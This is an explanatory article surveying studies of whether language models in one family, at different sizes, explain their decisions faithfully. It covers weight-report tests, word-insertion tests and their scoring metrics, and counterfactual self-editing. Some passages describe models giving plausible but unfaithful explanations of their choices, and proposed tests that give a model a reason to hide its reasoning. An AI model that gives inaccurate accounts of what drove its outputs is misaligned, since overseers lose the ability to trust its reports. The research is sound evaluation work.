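# How language models of different sizes in one family explain their own decisions

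## What is being compared, and why within one family

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question and, if asked, explain its answer. The explanation is also generated text, and it may or may not describe what produced the answer. Researchers test it by comparing it with the model's behaviour. Most developers release their models in several sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, for example, includes versions from 0.6 billion parameters (0.6B) to 32 billion (32B). Running the same test across a family should show whether larger models explain themselves more accurately. Published results conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

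Suppose a model has to choose between two flats, A cheaper and B quieter, and picks A. When a researcher asks how much each consideration counted, the model puts price at 60 and noise at 30 on a scale up to 100. One choice can't confirm or refute that, but many can. The researcher shows the model dozens of pairs in which price and quiet vary independently, records the picks, and fits a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns differences between two options into a probability of choosing one of them:

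log-odds of choosing A = c + w₁ × (A's advantage on price) + w₂ × (A's advantage on quiet)

The constant c accounts for any tendency to pick whichever flat comes first. If the fit gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, price counts twice as much as noise in this model's choices, and the reply of 60 and 30 gave the right proportions. The formula also shows how much each factor contributes to a single decision. If A's advantage on price is 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and B's advantage on quiet is 0.8, price contributes 1.0 towards A and noise 0.8 towards B. With c at zero, the model picks A with a probability of about 55%.

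In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It covered a hundred kinds of choice, such as choosing between condos, with five attributes in each. They first trained random preferences into both models. The weights the models reported for the attributes correlated at about 0.5 with the weights inferred from their choices.

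The fitted weights are one measure of *attribution*, which is how much a part of the input, or an attribute of an option, influenced the output. A *self-report* is what the model says when asked about its own decision or internal state. A self-report such as "price 60, noise 30" is a *reported attribution*. *Faithfulness* is how closely a self-report matches what drove the behaviour, and it is measured differently in each study. *Plausibility* is how convincing a person finds the explanation.

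An explanation can be plausible and still be completely unfaithful to how the decision was made. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between New York hotels and found five that simply took whichever hotel was listed first. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, did so every time, and Qwen 3 0.6B did so 98.5% of the time. Kireyev didn't ask for reasons, but if either model had cited price or guest reviews, its explanation would have sounded sensible and been false. Psychologists have had the same worry about people since Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that we often cannot tell what influenced us and give a plausible reason instead. Later work suggests that people report their reasons more accurately than this, at least for choices like the one between flats. Plunkett and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which human reports correlated with inferred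 weights at about 0.8.

Inferred weights are also open to dispute. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each graded low, medium or high on four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A formula fitted to the choices predicted 80% of new ones, but its top attribute matched the one the model named only 61% of the time. Freedman and Toni call their formula a reconstruction rather than direct access to the truth, and some of the mismatch does seem to come from errors in the formula. The model and formula disagreed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two leading attributes were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where one attribute led most clearly.

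Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the formula and the model picked different attributes, and deleted one attribute at a time from the description. Deleting the formula's pick changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. So the formula was better at identifying what influenced the choice, though the attribute the model named often mattered too.

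### Three questions that are easy to run together

Comparing models of different sizes raises three questions: whether their reports differ, whether larger models' reports match their behaviour better, and, if so, whether the models have information about their own workings. A study can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

Showing that reports differ takes no ground truth at all. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, asked three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 how confident they were in their answers about whether one sentence follows from another. Average stated confidence was 99% for the 7B model, almost the same for the 13B, and 90% for the 70B. That is a difference in reports, and by itself it could mean that the big model is more honest or merely more modest. The share of correct answers settles it in this case: 85%,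 88% and 91% respectively, so the 70B model's figure was much the closest. (Confidence is a report about being right, which is a different thing from a report about causes.)

Freedman and Toni's data include a small within-family comparison of reports about causes. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, on three subjects, with and without extended thinking. In all six comparisons, GPT-5-mini named the inferred attribute more often than GPT-5-nano did. In five of the six, however, the formula also predicted GPT-5-mini's choices better, and any model's reports will look worse when checked against a less accurate formula. In the sixth, software without extended thinking, the formula predicted both models about equally well (86% and 87%), yet GPT-5-mini still named the inferred attribute 62% of the time and GPT-5-nano 37%, a gap that the formula's accuracy can't easily explain.

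Even a clean improvement with size would not settle whether larger models know themselves better, because a model can describe itself correctly without consulting anything inside itself. Most buyers want a cheap, quiet flat, for example, so a model whose choices and explanations both follow common sense will score well, and a larger model may simply have more common sense. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, suspect this of their own results. Before they had trained any preferences into their Qwen 3 models, every size above 0.6B already reported its weights better than chance, and the effect grew with scale. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) found larger models more faithful within each family, but they caution that on everyday common-sense tasks, an accurate model probably has no conflict between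 the plausible reason and the true one.

Models trained to have random preferences, like those Plunkett and colleagues used, can't rely on common sense to guess what they prefer. But the training might also have instilled a habit of reporting accurately without looking inward. Atkinson and colleagues therefore also require *grounding*, which means that the same internal process that produces the behaviour must cause the report. Other researchers look for *privileged access*, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains as access that an outside observer with the same behavioural data would lack.

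### Siblings may decide differently

A comparison across model sizes is more complicated than a study of one model because the decision process that the models' reports are supposed to match can also change with size.

Kireyev's hotel data show how much models in one family can differ in what drives their choices. Kireyev used each model's choices to estimate how much it would pay for one extra point of guest rating on a ten-point scale, at a nightly rate of about $250. The estimate was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. If GPT-5.4's explanation cited price as the most important factor and Nano's cited reviews, both could be right. If both cited price, perhaps only GPT-5.4's would be. Comparing the explanations with each other, without looking at the choices, would therefore not show whether they were faithful.

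Kireyev's figure is the weight on reviews divided by the weight on price. It is a ratio because a model that chooses consistently gets larger fitted weights on everything than a less consistent model with the same priorities. Among the open models that responded to price, bigger ones tended to put more weight on it (a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of parameter count), but much of that trend reflects more consistent choices. Willingness to pay, which removes the effect of consistency, was not significantly related to a public index of general capability. The trend in raw price weights also does not hold in every family, since Qwen 3 4B put more weight on price than Qwen 3 8B.

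Models of different sizes in one family can also differ in which words most influence their answers. Rai and colleagues fine-tuned the three Llama 2 models on two classification tasks and used two standard attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, to find the three most influential words in each input. They scored the overlap between two models' lists as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists, so lists with one word in common score 0.2 and lists with two in common score 0.5. On the sentence task, the 70B and 7B models averaged 0.19 with LIME and 0.34 with SHAP. The 70B and 13B models averaged 0.57 with SHAP. In the examples that Rai and colleagues print, all three models give the right answer but rely on different words.

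It is less certain how much of this is due to size. LIME and SHAP are known to be unstable, and they disagree widely with each other here. Each Llama 2 model also started from its own random weights, so two 7B models trained separately might differ too. But the cause hardly matters for judging self-reports, because each model needs its own ground truth either way. Scoring a small model's explanation against the large model's reasons, or against a person's, would come closer to measuring plausibility.

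### What a family holds fixed, and what it doesn't

A *model family* is a set of models released under one name with similar design and training. Models within a family can still differ a lot, but comparing across families adds more variation. A small Llama and a large Qwen differ in training text, in design, and in the later tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and any of these could change how a model explains itself. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families and found that models of equal size from different families could differ considerably even in plain task accuracy. Staying within one family removes some of this variation.

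Llama 2 is one of the cleanest families for comparing model sizes because Meta trained the 7B, 13B and 70B versions separately, from scratch, on the same two trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Rai and colleagues chose it for that reason. They didn't mix in later Llama releases because differences in training data would confound the comparison. They also decided against Qwen, whose training data they considered less transparently documented.

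Their caution about later Llamas was justified. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) announcement describes 1B and 3B text models, plus 11B and 90B models that also accept images. A researcher who wants larger text-only models has to use Llama 3.1, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists at 8B, 70B and 405B. Meta made the small Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of the network. It then restored performance by distillation, training the pruned network to reproduce the token-by-token scores of the 8B and 70B models. Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, reports up to nine trillion tokens of training text from a new mix of sources, compared with about fifteen trillion for the Llama 3 models.

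So a comparison of Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 70B varies parameter count, amount of training text, data mix and training method all at once. Of these differences, distillation makes self-reports hardest to interpret. A small model trained to imitate a large one could learn how the large one talks about its decisions without learning to decide the same way. Both would then give the same report, but it would be accurate for only one of them. Nobody has shown that this happens in Llama 3.2, but comparing sizes alone could not rule it out.

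Some studies do not address this problem. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), which studies attribution in the psychological sense of whether a model credits someone's success to effort or to luck, compares Llama models from 1B to 70B. It describes the set-up as holding architecture and training corpus constant, though none of the Llama 2, 3, 3.1 or 3.2 releases contains both sizes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) groups 1B, 3B and 8B models together as "Llama-3.2", a release in which Meta lists no 8B. If the 8B model is actually Llama 3.1 8B, the study compares a model with two smaller ones pruned from it. Its trend may still be right, but damage from pruning, rather than size, could then explain the 1B model's poor results.

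Parameter count can be ambiguous too. The largest Gemma model in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* has 26 billion parameters but uses only 4 billion of them on any one token, so it is much larger than the 4B model by total parameters but about the same size by active parameters. OpenAI publishes no parameter counts for GPT-5.4, Mini and Nano, so Kireyev ranks them by size but leaves them out of any correlation with size. Comparisons within a closed family like this can show that a larger model does better, but not how much larger it had to be.

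### Explaining afterwards and reasoning beforehand

In the flat example, the model explains its choice after making it. Many models instead write their reasoning before answering, and the two kinds of text need different tests. Siegel and colleagues distinguish *explanatory* faithfulness, whether a text accurately describes how the model decided, from *causal* faithfulness, whether the answer depends on the text. An explanation written after the answer can be accurate but cannot have caused the answer, while reasoning written beforehand can be causally faithful and may still omit a factor that influenced the answer.

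Writing the reasoning first can also change the decision. When Kireyev had models reason in writing before booking, the premium for a better-reviewed hotel fell in all five models that completed the exercise. For Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini, it dropped from $1,020 to $147 per rating point. A report about choices made with reasoning therefore has to be checked against choices made the same way. Plunkett and colleagues instead told the model, in a fresh conversation, to make the choice and report only its weights, so that it had no earlier choices to infer its preferences from.

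The tests in use differ mainly in what they accept as the truth about the model:

| Kind of test | What serves as ground truth |
|---|---|
| Insert a word and see whether the explanation mentions it | Whether the insertion changed the answer |
| Ask the model to name, remove or change the deciding words | Whether the answer changes when those words do |
| Give the explanation to an observer, who predicts the model's other answers | The answers the model then gives |
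| Cut short or alter the reasoning written before an answer | Whether the answer changes |
| Ask for the weight of each attribute in a choice | Weights fitted to many of the model's choices |
| Ask about an internal state | A state that researchers planted in, or read from, the model's activations (its internal signals) |
| Compare the model's account of itself with an outsider's | The model's own behaviour or word probabilities, with the outsider's accuracy as the bar to beat |

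## Tests that insert a word and see whether the explanation mentions it

In the study of 75 models described above, researchers add one word to a question, check whether the model's answer changes, and then look for the word in the model's explanation. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, gives an example from Qwen 2.5 72B. The model was asked "Where do you play board games?" and could choose a shelf, a toy store, a shelter, a house or a den. It gave "house" a probability of 91%. When the question became "Where do you relentlessly play board games?", it gave "den" 97%. The added word must have caused the switch, since nothing else in the question had changed. But the model's new explanation described dens as cosy and "house" as a vague answer, without mentioning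 "relentlessly".

Sometimes the explanation does mention the inserted word. In one example, the same model answered that expressing yourself is the best way to be "understood". When "puckishly" was inserted before "expressing", it changed its answer to "fun" and explained that puckish behaviour is playful and mischievous.

Most insertions don't change the answer. For example, when the researchers changed "analyze some material" to "nutritionally analyze some material", the model still chose the science lab, but its explanation now mentioned nutritional content. Each insertion has one of four outcomes. If the word changed the answer, naming it in the explanation is a hit and leaving it out is a miss. If the word made no difference, naming it is a false alarm and leaving it out is correct. When explaining its answer, the model is given only the altered question, with no indication of which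 word was inserted.

The inserted words are random adjectives placed before nouns and random adverbs placed before verbs. Since most random insertions produce nonsense, Siegel and colleagues had a language model judge whether each altered sentence still made sense and kept the top 5%. Some odd sentences remained, including one in which rain falls "hysterically". The researchers also had every model pick its most probable next token at each step, so that an answer could not change by chance.

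### From missed words to a correlation

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced this method as the Counterfactual Test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it left out an inserted word that had changed the model's answer. To find such words, they tried random insertions and also trained a second model to propose edits. Their unfaithfulness score was the percentage of test questions for which they found an insertion that exposed an unfaithful explanation, so it depended partly on how good the search was, as they point out. Omitting the word shows that an explanation is unfaithful, but mentioning it doesn't show that the rest of the explanation is faithful. They tested only one model, T5-base, so their results can't be compared across model sizes.

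Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, found two faults in this test. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, since that would include every word that mattered. The test also checks only whether the answer changes, not how far the probabilities move. An insertion that moves an option's probability from 49% to 51% can count as influential, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

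Their replacement, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), uses all the insertions and measures how far each one moved the model's probabilities. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes across all the options. In the board-game question, "house" fell from 90.7% to 3.0% and "den" rose from 9.3% to 97.0%, so the distance is (0.877 + 0.877) / 2, or about 0.88. The CCT score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The score is zero if mentions are unrelated to influence, and positive if explanations mention influential words more often than words that barely mattered. Repeating the whole question in the explanation no longer improves the score, because mentioning every word doesn't distinguish the influential ones from the rest.

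*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adapts this design to measure how much each insertion changes the model's uncertainty, because the explanations it evaluates are meant to account for uncertainty rather than the answer.

The 2024 paper also contains the first comparison within one model family using this method. It tested the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, which were pretrained but not yet tuned into assistants. Each prompt contained 20 worked examples with explanations written by people, for the model to imitate. The three datasets were e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), ComVE (which of two sentences violates common sense) and ECQA (common-sense questions with five options). The models gave their explanation either before or after their answer.

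| CCT score | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, answer first | 0.245 | 0.227 | 0.411 |
| e-SNLI, explanation first | 0.141 | 0.189 | 0.304 |
| ComVE, answer first | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.172 |
| ComVE, explanation first | 0.125 | 0.201 | 0.238 |
| ECQA, answer first | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.083 |
| ECQA, explanation first | 0.065 | 0.036 | 0.038 |

The 70B model beats the 13B in all six rows, though by only 0.002 on ECQA with the explanation first. The 13B beats the 7B in only three. Siegel and colleagues conclude that faithfulness increases with size on these tasks. That is fair for the largest model on e-SNLI and ComVE, but the table gives little evidence of a steady increase with size, and gaps of one or two hundredths could easily be noise.

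The ECQA results also show why the original test was misleading. The example explanations in ECQA describe at length why each wrong option is wrong, and the models imitated them. Their explanations repeated so much of the question that they usually contained the inserted word, whether or not it had changed the answer. When the 70B model answered before explaining and an insertion changed its answer, its explanation left out the inserted word only 24% of the time on ECQA, compared with 70% on ComVE. ECQA explanations therefore scored best of the three sets on the original test, even though the model's CCT score on ECQA is close to zero.

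The CCT needs the probability of every option, which companies often don't release for their models. In the 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues therefore went back to recording only whether the answer changed, but kept the correlation. This version, the phi-CCT, is named after the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables. It brings back the problem of 49% and 51%, but such borderline cases were rare. Across all their experimental settings, phi-CCT scores accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT scores, while scores on the original test accounted for only 6%.

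### How wordiness affects the score

Repeating the question can't inflate a correlation, but the correlation still depends on how much a model tends to write. Suppose 20 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer. A terse model mentions 6 of those 20 words and 49 of the 980 that made no difference. A wordy model mentions 16 of the 20 and 490 of the 980.

| | Terse | Wordy |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.30 | 0.80 |
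| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| phi-CCT | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The original Counterfactual Test looks only at the hit rate and puts the wordy model far ahead. The phi-CCT puts the terse one ahead, although the gap between hits and false alarms is slightly larger for the wordy model. The formula shows why. With h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate, and k for the number of insertions that changed the answer divided by the number that didn't,

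phi = √k × (h − f) / √[(kh + f) × (k(1 − h) + 1 − f)]

When k is small, as it is here (20/980), the first bracket in the denominator is almost entirely f, so false alarms lower the score. The terse model mentioned 55 words, of which 6 (11%) had mattered. The wordy model mentioned 506, of which 16 (3%) had mattered. The terse model's mentions are therefore better evidence that a word mattered, but the wordy model's omissions are better evidence that a word didn't, because only 0.8% of the words it left out had mattered, compared with 1.5% for the terse model.

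This could distort a comparison between sizes. If the terse model were the 7B member of a family and the wordy one the 70B member, the phi-CCT would show faithfulness falling with size, and the original test would show it rising steeply. Both results would mostly reflect how much each model writes.

Phi-CCT also depends on how often insertions change the answer. If the terse model's answers changed 10% of the time instead of 2%, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, its phi-CCT would be 0.28 rather than 0.15. So a small model whose answers change easily can outscore a more stable model in the same family that has the same hit and false-alarm rates. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of the 72B Qwen model that Siegel and colleagues use as an illustration.

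Their remedy is F-AUROC, short for faithfulness measured by the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve is a standard way to judge a detector with adjustable sensitivity. Here the explanation is the detector, influential words are what it should detect, and requesting longer or shorter explanations changes its sensitivity. Siegel and colleagues gave each instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are) five versions of the prompt. They requested "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive" explanations in four versions and didn't mention length in the fifth. They plotted each version's false-alarm rate and hit rate as a point on a graph, added the corner points for never and always mentioning the word, drew the outer boundary, and measured the area beneath it. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means that mentions don't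 help identify influential words.

If the terse and wordy explainers are really one model under two length instructions, the boundary runs from (0, 0) through (0.05, 0.30) and (0.50, 0.80) to (1, 1). The area under it is

0.05 × 0.15 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.705

F-AUROC does not depend directly on how rare influential words are or how long the model's explanations usually are. However, a model that ignored the instruction about length would get 0.625 if it was always terse and 0.65 if it was always wordy. Siegel and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a model that can adjust its level of detail to score higher than one that can't. F-AUROC therefore partly measures how well a model follows instructions about length. Larger models may well be better at this, which could explain some of any rise in F-AUROC with size.

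### The 75 models

The final version of the 2025 study uses the same three datasets as the Llama 2 experiment, with 20,000 insertions in each. It covers 34 pretrained models and 41 instruction-tuned ones. The smallest has 0.5B parameters. Among models whose size is public, the largest is a Qwen 1.5 model with 110B, and no other family goes above 72B. The study tested each instruction-tuned model with and without human-written explanations to imitate, and under all five length instructions. In total, it covered 2,664 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

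Larger models did better on every metric that Siegel and colleagues considered. In the early version, which covered 62 models from eight families, F-AUROC rose with size within each family. These scores are averages over the datasets and the two orders of answering and explaining, so a family's average can rise with size even if a larger model scores lower than a smaller one in some of these conditions, as Llama 2 13B did.

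The 13 families provide unequal evidence about the effect of size. Claude and GPT-4o have one model each. The Mistral family combines three releases from different dates because Mistral often releases only one size at a time. Gemma 1, OLMo 2 and Yi 1 have two sizes each, which can show only a rise or fall between them. The best evidence comes from Qwen 2.5, which has seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B.

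For Qwen 2.5, Siegel and colleagues plotted hits (mentions of inserted words that changed the answer) against false alarms (mentions of inserted words that didn't) at each model size. The larger models had more hits and fewer false alarms, so their curves lay further out than those of the smaller models. Longer explanations alone can't produce that pattern, because a model that merely writes more will mention more of both kinds of word. Larger Qwen models therefore seem to be better at picking out the words that changed their answers, at least in this test.

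Wordiness does explain a different result from the same study. By the phi-CCT, the most faithful explanations came from instruction-tuned models on ECQA and from pretrained models on e-SNLI. The pretrained models imitated human explanations, which are longer than the instruction-tuned models' explanations on ECQA and shorter on e-SNLI. So the shorter explanations scored higher on both datasets, as in the invented example. At a given size, the two kinds of model often lay close to the same curve of hits against false alarms, but at different points. Changing a model's size moved the curve, while instruction tuning mostly changed how much the model mentioned.

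The results are least reliable for the smallest models. The program that reads the responses needs the answer and explanation in a set format, which some of these models often failed to produce. Siegel and colleagues counted such responses as wrong answers, so a few models scored below random guessing. These models also gave fewer usable explanations, and in some settings their faithfulness scores were extremely uncertain. A jump between 0.5B and 1.5B may therefore be due more to formatting than to self-knowledge. Comparisons among the middle and larger sizes are more reliable, although on ComVE even those rest on few influential insertions, about 280 out of 20,000 (1.4%).

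### Accuracy and faithfulness rise together

Within each family, larger models also answered more of the questions correctly, so it is hard to tell whether size itself matters or only the accuracy that comes with it. Accuracy probably does matter, because a model that is close to guessing may change its answer for no reason that an explanation could name. On ComVE, where guessing gives 50%, Llama 2 7B got 55% when it answered first, and its CCT score was 0.040.

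Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better CCT score, though. Llama 2 13B got 76% on the same task, a gain of 20 percentage points, but its CCT score was 0.036. The score rose to 0.172 only with the 70B model, which answered 98% correctly. Even very capable models can change their answers for strange reasons. Qwen 2.5 72B at first judged "He put a pig into the pan" to be more absurd than "He put stake into the pan". After the test inserted "undamaged" before "pan" in the pig sentence, the model switched to the other sentence. Although "stake" had been there from the start, the model now explained that it was probably a misspelling of "steak".

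It is easy to see why "puckishly" moved the answer to "fun", and anyone explaining that answer would be likely to mention the word. Siegel and colleagues caution about this overlap between plausible and true reasons, partly because pretrained models that only imitated human explanations did about as well as instruction-tuned ones. They suggest two kinds of task that could separate a plausible explanation from a true one. The first would have several reasonable routes to the answer, with insertions that affect only some of them. The second would give the model a reason to hide its route, for instance by making the best score depend on a clue it had been told to ignore.

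### What counts as a mention

The program that checks for mentions only matches text. It counts the inserted word or another word with the same stem, so it sometimes counts a word that isn't a real mention or misses a mention that uses different words.

In one ComVE question, Qwen 2.5 72B had to choose which of two sentences violated common sense, although neither did. One described a mouse as an input device, and the other described waiting in line as something for patient people. The model chose the sentence about waiting. After the researchers added "unfalteringly" to that sentence, the model chose the one about the mouse instead, explaining that a mouse can also be a rodent. In its explanation, the model quoted the altered sentence in full and called it logical. The program recorded a hit because the quotation contained "unfalteringly", even though the model did not cite the word as a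 reason for its choice.

The reverse happened in a question about people competing for resources. Adding "crushingly" raised the probability of "stress" from 70% to 86%, and the model now referred in its explanation to people in "intense competition", where before it had said only that they compete. "Intense" is probably a paraphrase of "crushingly", but the program could not detect this and recorded no mention. The test also misses bad logic. Llama 2 70B explained one of its answers by saying that some horses were "joyous, so they are not scrawny", and the explanation counted in the model's favour because "joyous" was the inserted word and had moved the probabilities a good deal. Siegel and colleagues tried using a language model to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that it would introduce other errors.

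It isn't clear how these errors affect comparisons between sizes. String matching understates larger models' faithfulness if they paraphrase more than smaller ones, and overstates it if they quote the question more.

Another limit is that the test changes only one word at a time. Suppose a question already contains a good enough reason for the answer, and the inserted word supplies a second one. The answer stays the same, so the test counts the word as unimportant, even if the model relied on both reasons equally. An explanation that correctly mentions both would then be scored as a false alarm. The test also covers only the inserted adjectives and adverbs. In the flat example from the previous section, it could show whether a model's explanation mentions that the word "sunny" changed its choice, but not whether price really counted twice as much as noise.

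Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests don't measure faithfulness. The tests compare a model's answers with its explanations, which in their view shows only whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other. The objection leaves the size trend intact as a finding about behaviour, because an inserted word that changes an answer did influence that answer, whatever happened inside the model. But the trend can't be treated as evidence of privileged access, since a careful reader of the altered question might have picked out the same words. Siegel has since joined Mayne, Kang and colleagues in arguing that existing faithfulness metrics are unsuitable for the most advanced models.

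### Raising the score without changing the size

Training can raise these scores substantially without changing the parameter count. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An explanation earned a reward if it named an inserted word that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't. With random words, phi-CCT scores rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. In a second experiment, which inserted hints such as a teacher's opinion about the right answer, the scores reached 0.66 and 0.61.

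These figures are not comparable with those from the 75-model study, because Cheah and colleagues balanced their data so that half the insertions changed the answer. Balancing alone raises the phi-CCT: the terse model in the invented example would go from 0.15 to 0.33 and the wordy one from 0.08 to 0.31, with no change in how either behaves. The starting scores also come from balanced data, so balancing does not explain the improvement.

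Cheah and colleagues also trained separate copies of the Llama and Qwen models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama, and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. When the same copies had to explain their answers in ordinary prose, they still tended to leave out the influential words, and often gave generic explanations. A model can therefore fail to mention an influence that it can identify when asked directly. If a small model scores lower than a larger one from the same family on an insertion test, it may be worse at identifying what influenced its decisions, or it may only be less likely to mention it.

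The improvement from reinforcement learning may be smaller than it seems. The researchers identified the influential insertions before training and didn't update the list as the models changed. A trained model's score could therefore rise partly because its decisions shifted to match the old list. The trained models' explanations also became shorter, especially when they left out the inserted word. What the models learned carried over only weakly from one kind of insertion to the other. Llama scored 0.18 on hints after training on random words, but training on hints didn't produce a similar gain on random words. Qwen showed no such transfer in either direction.

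## Tests that ask the model to name or change the words that decided its answer

The researcher picks the word in an insertion test, but other tests let the model choose what to change. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, showed Llama 2 70B a CV and asked whether the candidate suited a senior software engineering job. The model answered no. When they asked it to edit the CV, in five words or fewer, so that it would answer yes, it changed a biology degree to one in computer science. They gave the edited CV to the model in a new conversation and it answered yes, which confirmed that the edit could change its decision.

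Madsen and colleagues tested three requests of this kind:

| Request | What the model then reads in a new conversation | The explanation passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the text as little as possible so that the answer changes | The edited text | The model gives the new answer |
| List the words without which the answer would be impossible to determine | The text with those words masked | The model can no longer answer |
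| Mask those words in the text directly | The text as the model masked it | The model can no longer answer |

The edited text, which the model writes itself, is called a *counterfactual*. In the other two tests, the prompt allows the answer "unknown", so a model that reads "The movie was [REDACTED]" can say that it can't tell. In an earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to score the importance of every word in sentences from film reviews. According to Madsen and colleagues, the scores were poorly calibrated, and ChatGPT tended not to call a sentence positive or negative once words were missing. Madsen and colleagues based their test on this tendency.

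Listing the words that decided an answer is more demanding than editing them. An edit only has to change the model's answer, so in a review with five complaints, rewriting three might be enough. A list would need to cover all five, because it has to include every word from which the model could still work out the answer.

The check has to take place in a new conversation because a model that can still see the request may just give the answer it was asked to produce. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) measured this effect in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* by asking models to rewrite school maths problems so that they had a particular answer. In one example, a 70B Llama model had to write a problem with the answer 25. The correct answer to its new problem was 22, and the model answered 26 in a new conversation. Gemma 2 27B gave the target answer 6% of the time in a new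 conversation and 85% of the time when it could still see the request.

### Mixed results in the first comparisons

Madsen and colleagues compared Llama 2 at 7B and 70B, Falcon at 7B and 40B, and Mistral at 7B. The tasks were judging film reviews, answering two kinds of questions about short stories, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers scored explanations only when the model's original answer was correct.

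Faithfulness generally rose with model size, with many exceptions. Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B were very poor at listing the deciding words, but Mistral 7B did this better on film reviews than every other model, including one ten times its size. Falcon 40B was the best at masking words in film reviews, but it did worse than Falcon 7B on the simpler set of story questions. Neither Falcon model was good at writing counterfactuals. Llama 2 70B wrote reliable counterfactuals only for film reviews, and its word lists were reliable only for the other kinds of text. If larger models had a general ability to identify what drives their answers, it should help with all three requests.

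Dehghanighobadi and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six datasets. Llama 70B's edits produced the target answer more often than the 8B's on all six, for instance 94% against 42% of the time on film-review sentences, although the researchers write that the smaller models tended to succeed more often. Gemma 2 27B beat the 9B on four datasets, but on three of those the 9B produced a usable edit less than a fifth of the time. On sentence pairs, the 27B succeeded 23% of the time and the 9B 91%. Mistral's 24B model beat its 7B on two datasets, tied on one and lost on three. The two Llama models come from different releases, as do the two Mistral models, so each pair differs in more than size.

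### Ten models from two families

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested four Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B and six Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5B to 72B, enough sizes to show the shape of the trend. All were instruction-tuned. Each model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and decided whether one sentence follows from another in the e-SNLI dataset. It then changed the text as little as possible to try to reverse its answer, and classified the edited text.

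The researchers asked for the edit in three ways. The plain prompt stated the label and asked for a minimal change to reverse it. The chat-history prompt did the same with the model's original answer still in the conversation. The rationale-guided prompt first asked the model to list the words that caused the label, then allowed it to change only those words. The table shows how often the edit reversed the model's answer, averaged over the three prompts.

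| Model | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 4% | 20% |
| Llama 3B | 46% | 23% |
| Llama 8B | 90% | 63% |
| Llama 70B | 89% | 88% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen 3B | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen 14B | 80% | 87% |
| Qwen 32B | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen 72B | 87% | 94% |

Between the smallest and largest models, this flip rate rose from 0.042 to 0.893 for Llama on films and from 0.514 to 0.936 for Qwen on e-SNLI. Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in size adds about 12 percentage points on average, but the rate rose steeply at first and then levelled off. On films, Llama gained 86 points over the three doublings from 1B to 8B and lost one point over the next three. Qwen gained nothing between 32B and 72B on either task. The film percentages are all consistent with a test set of 199 reviews, so Qwen's two-point drop on films amounts to about four reviews.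 Only Llama on e-SNLI was still improving at its largest sizes.

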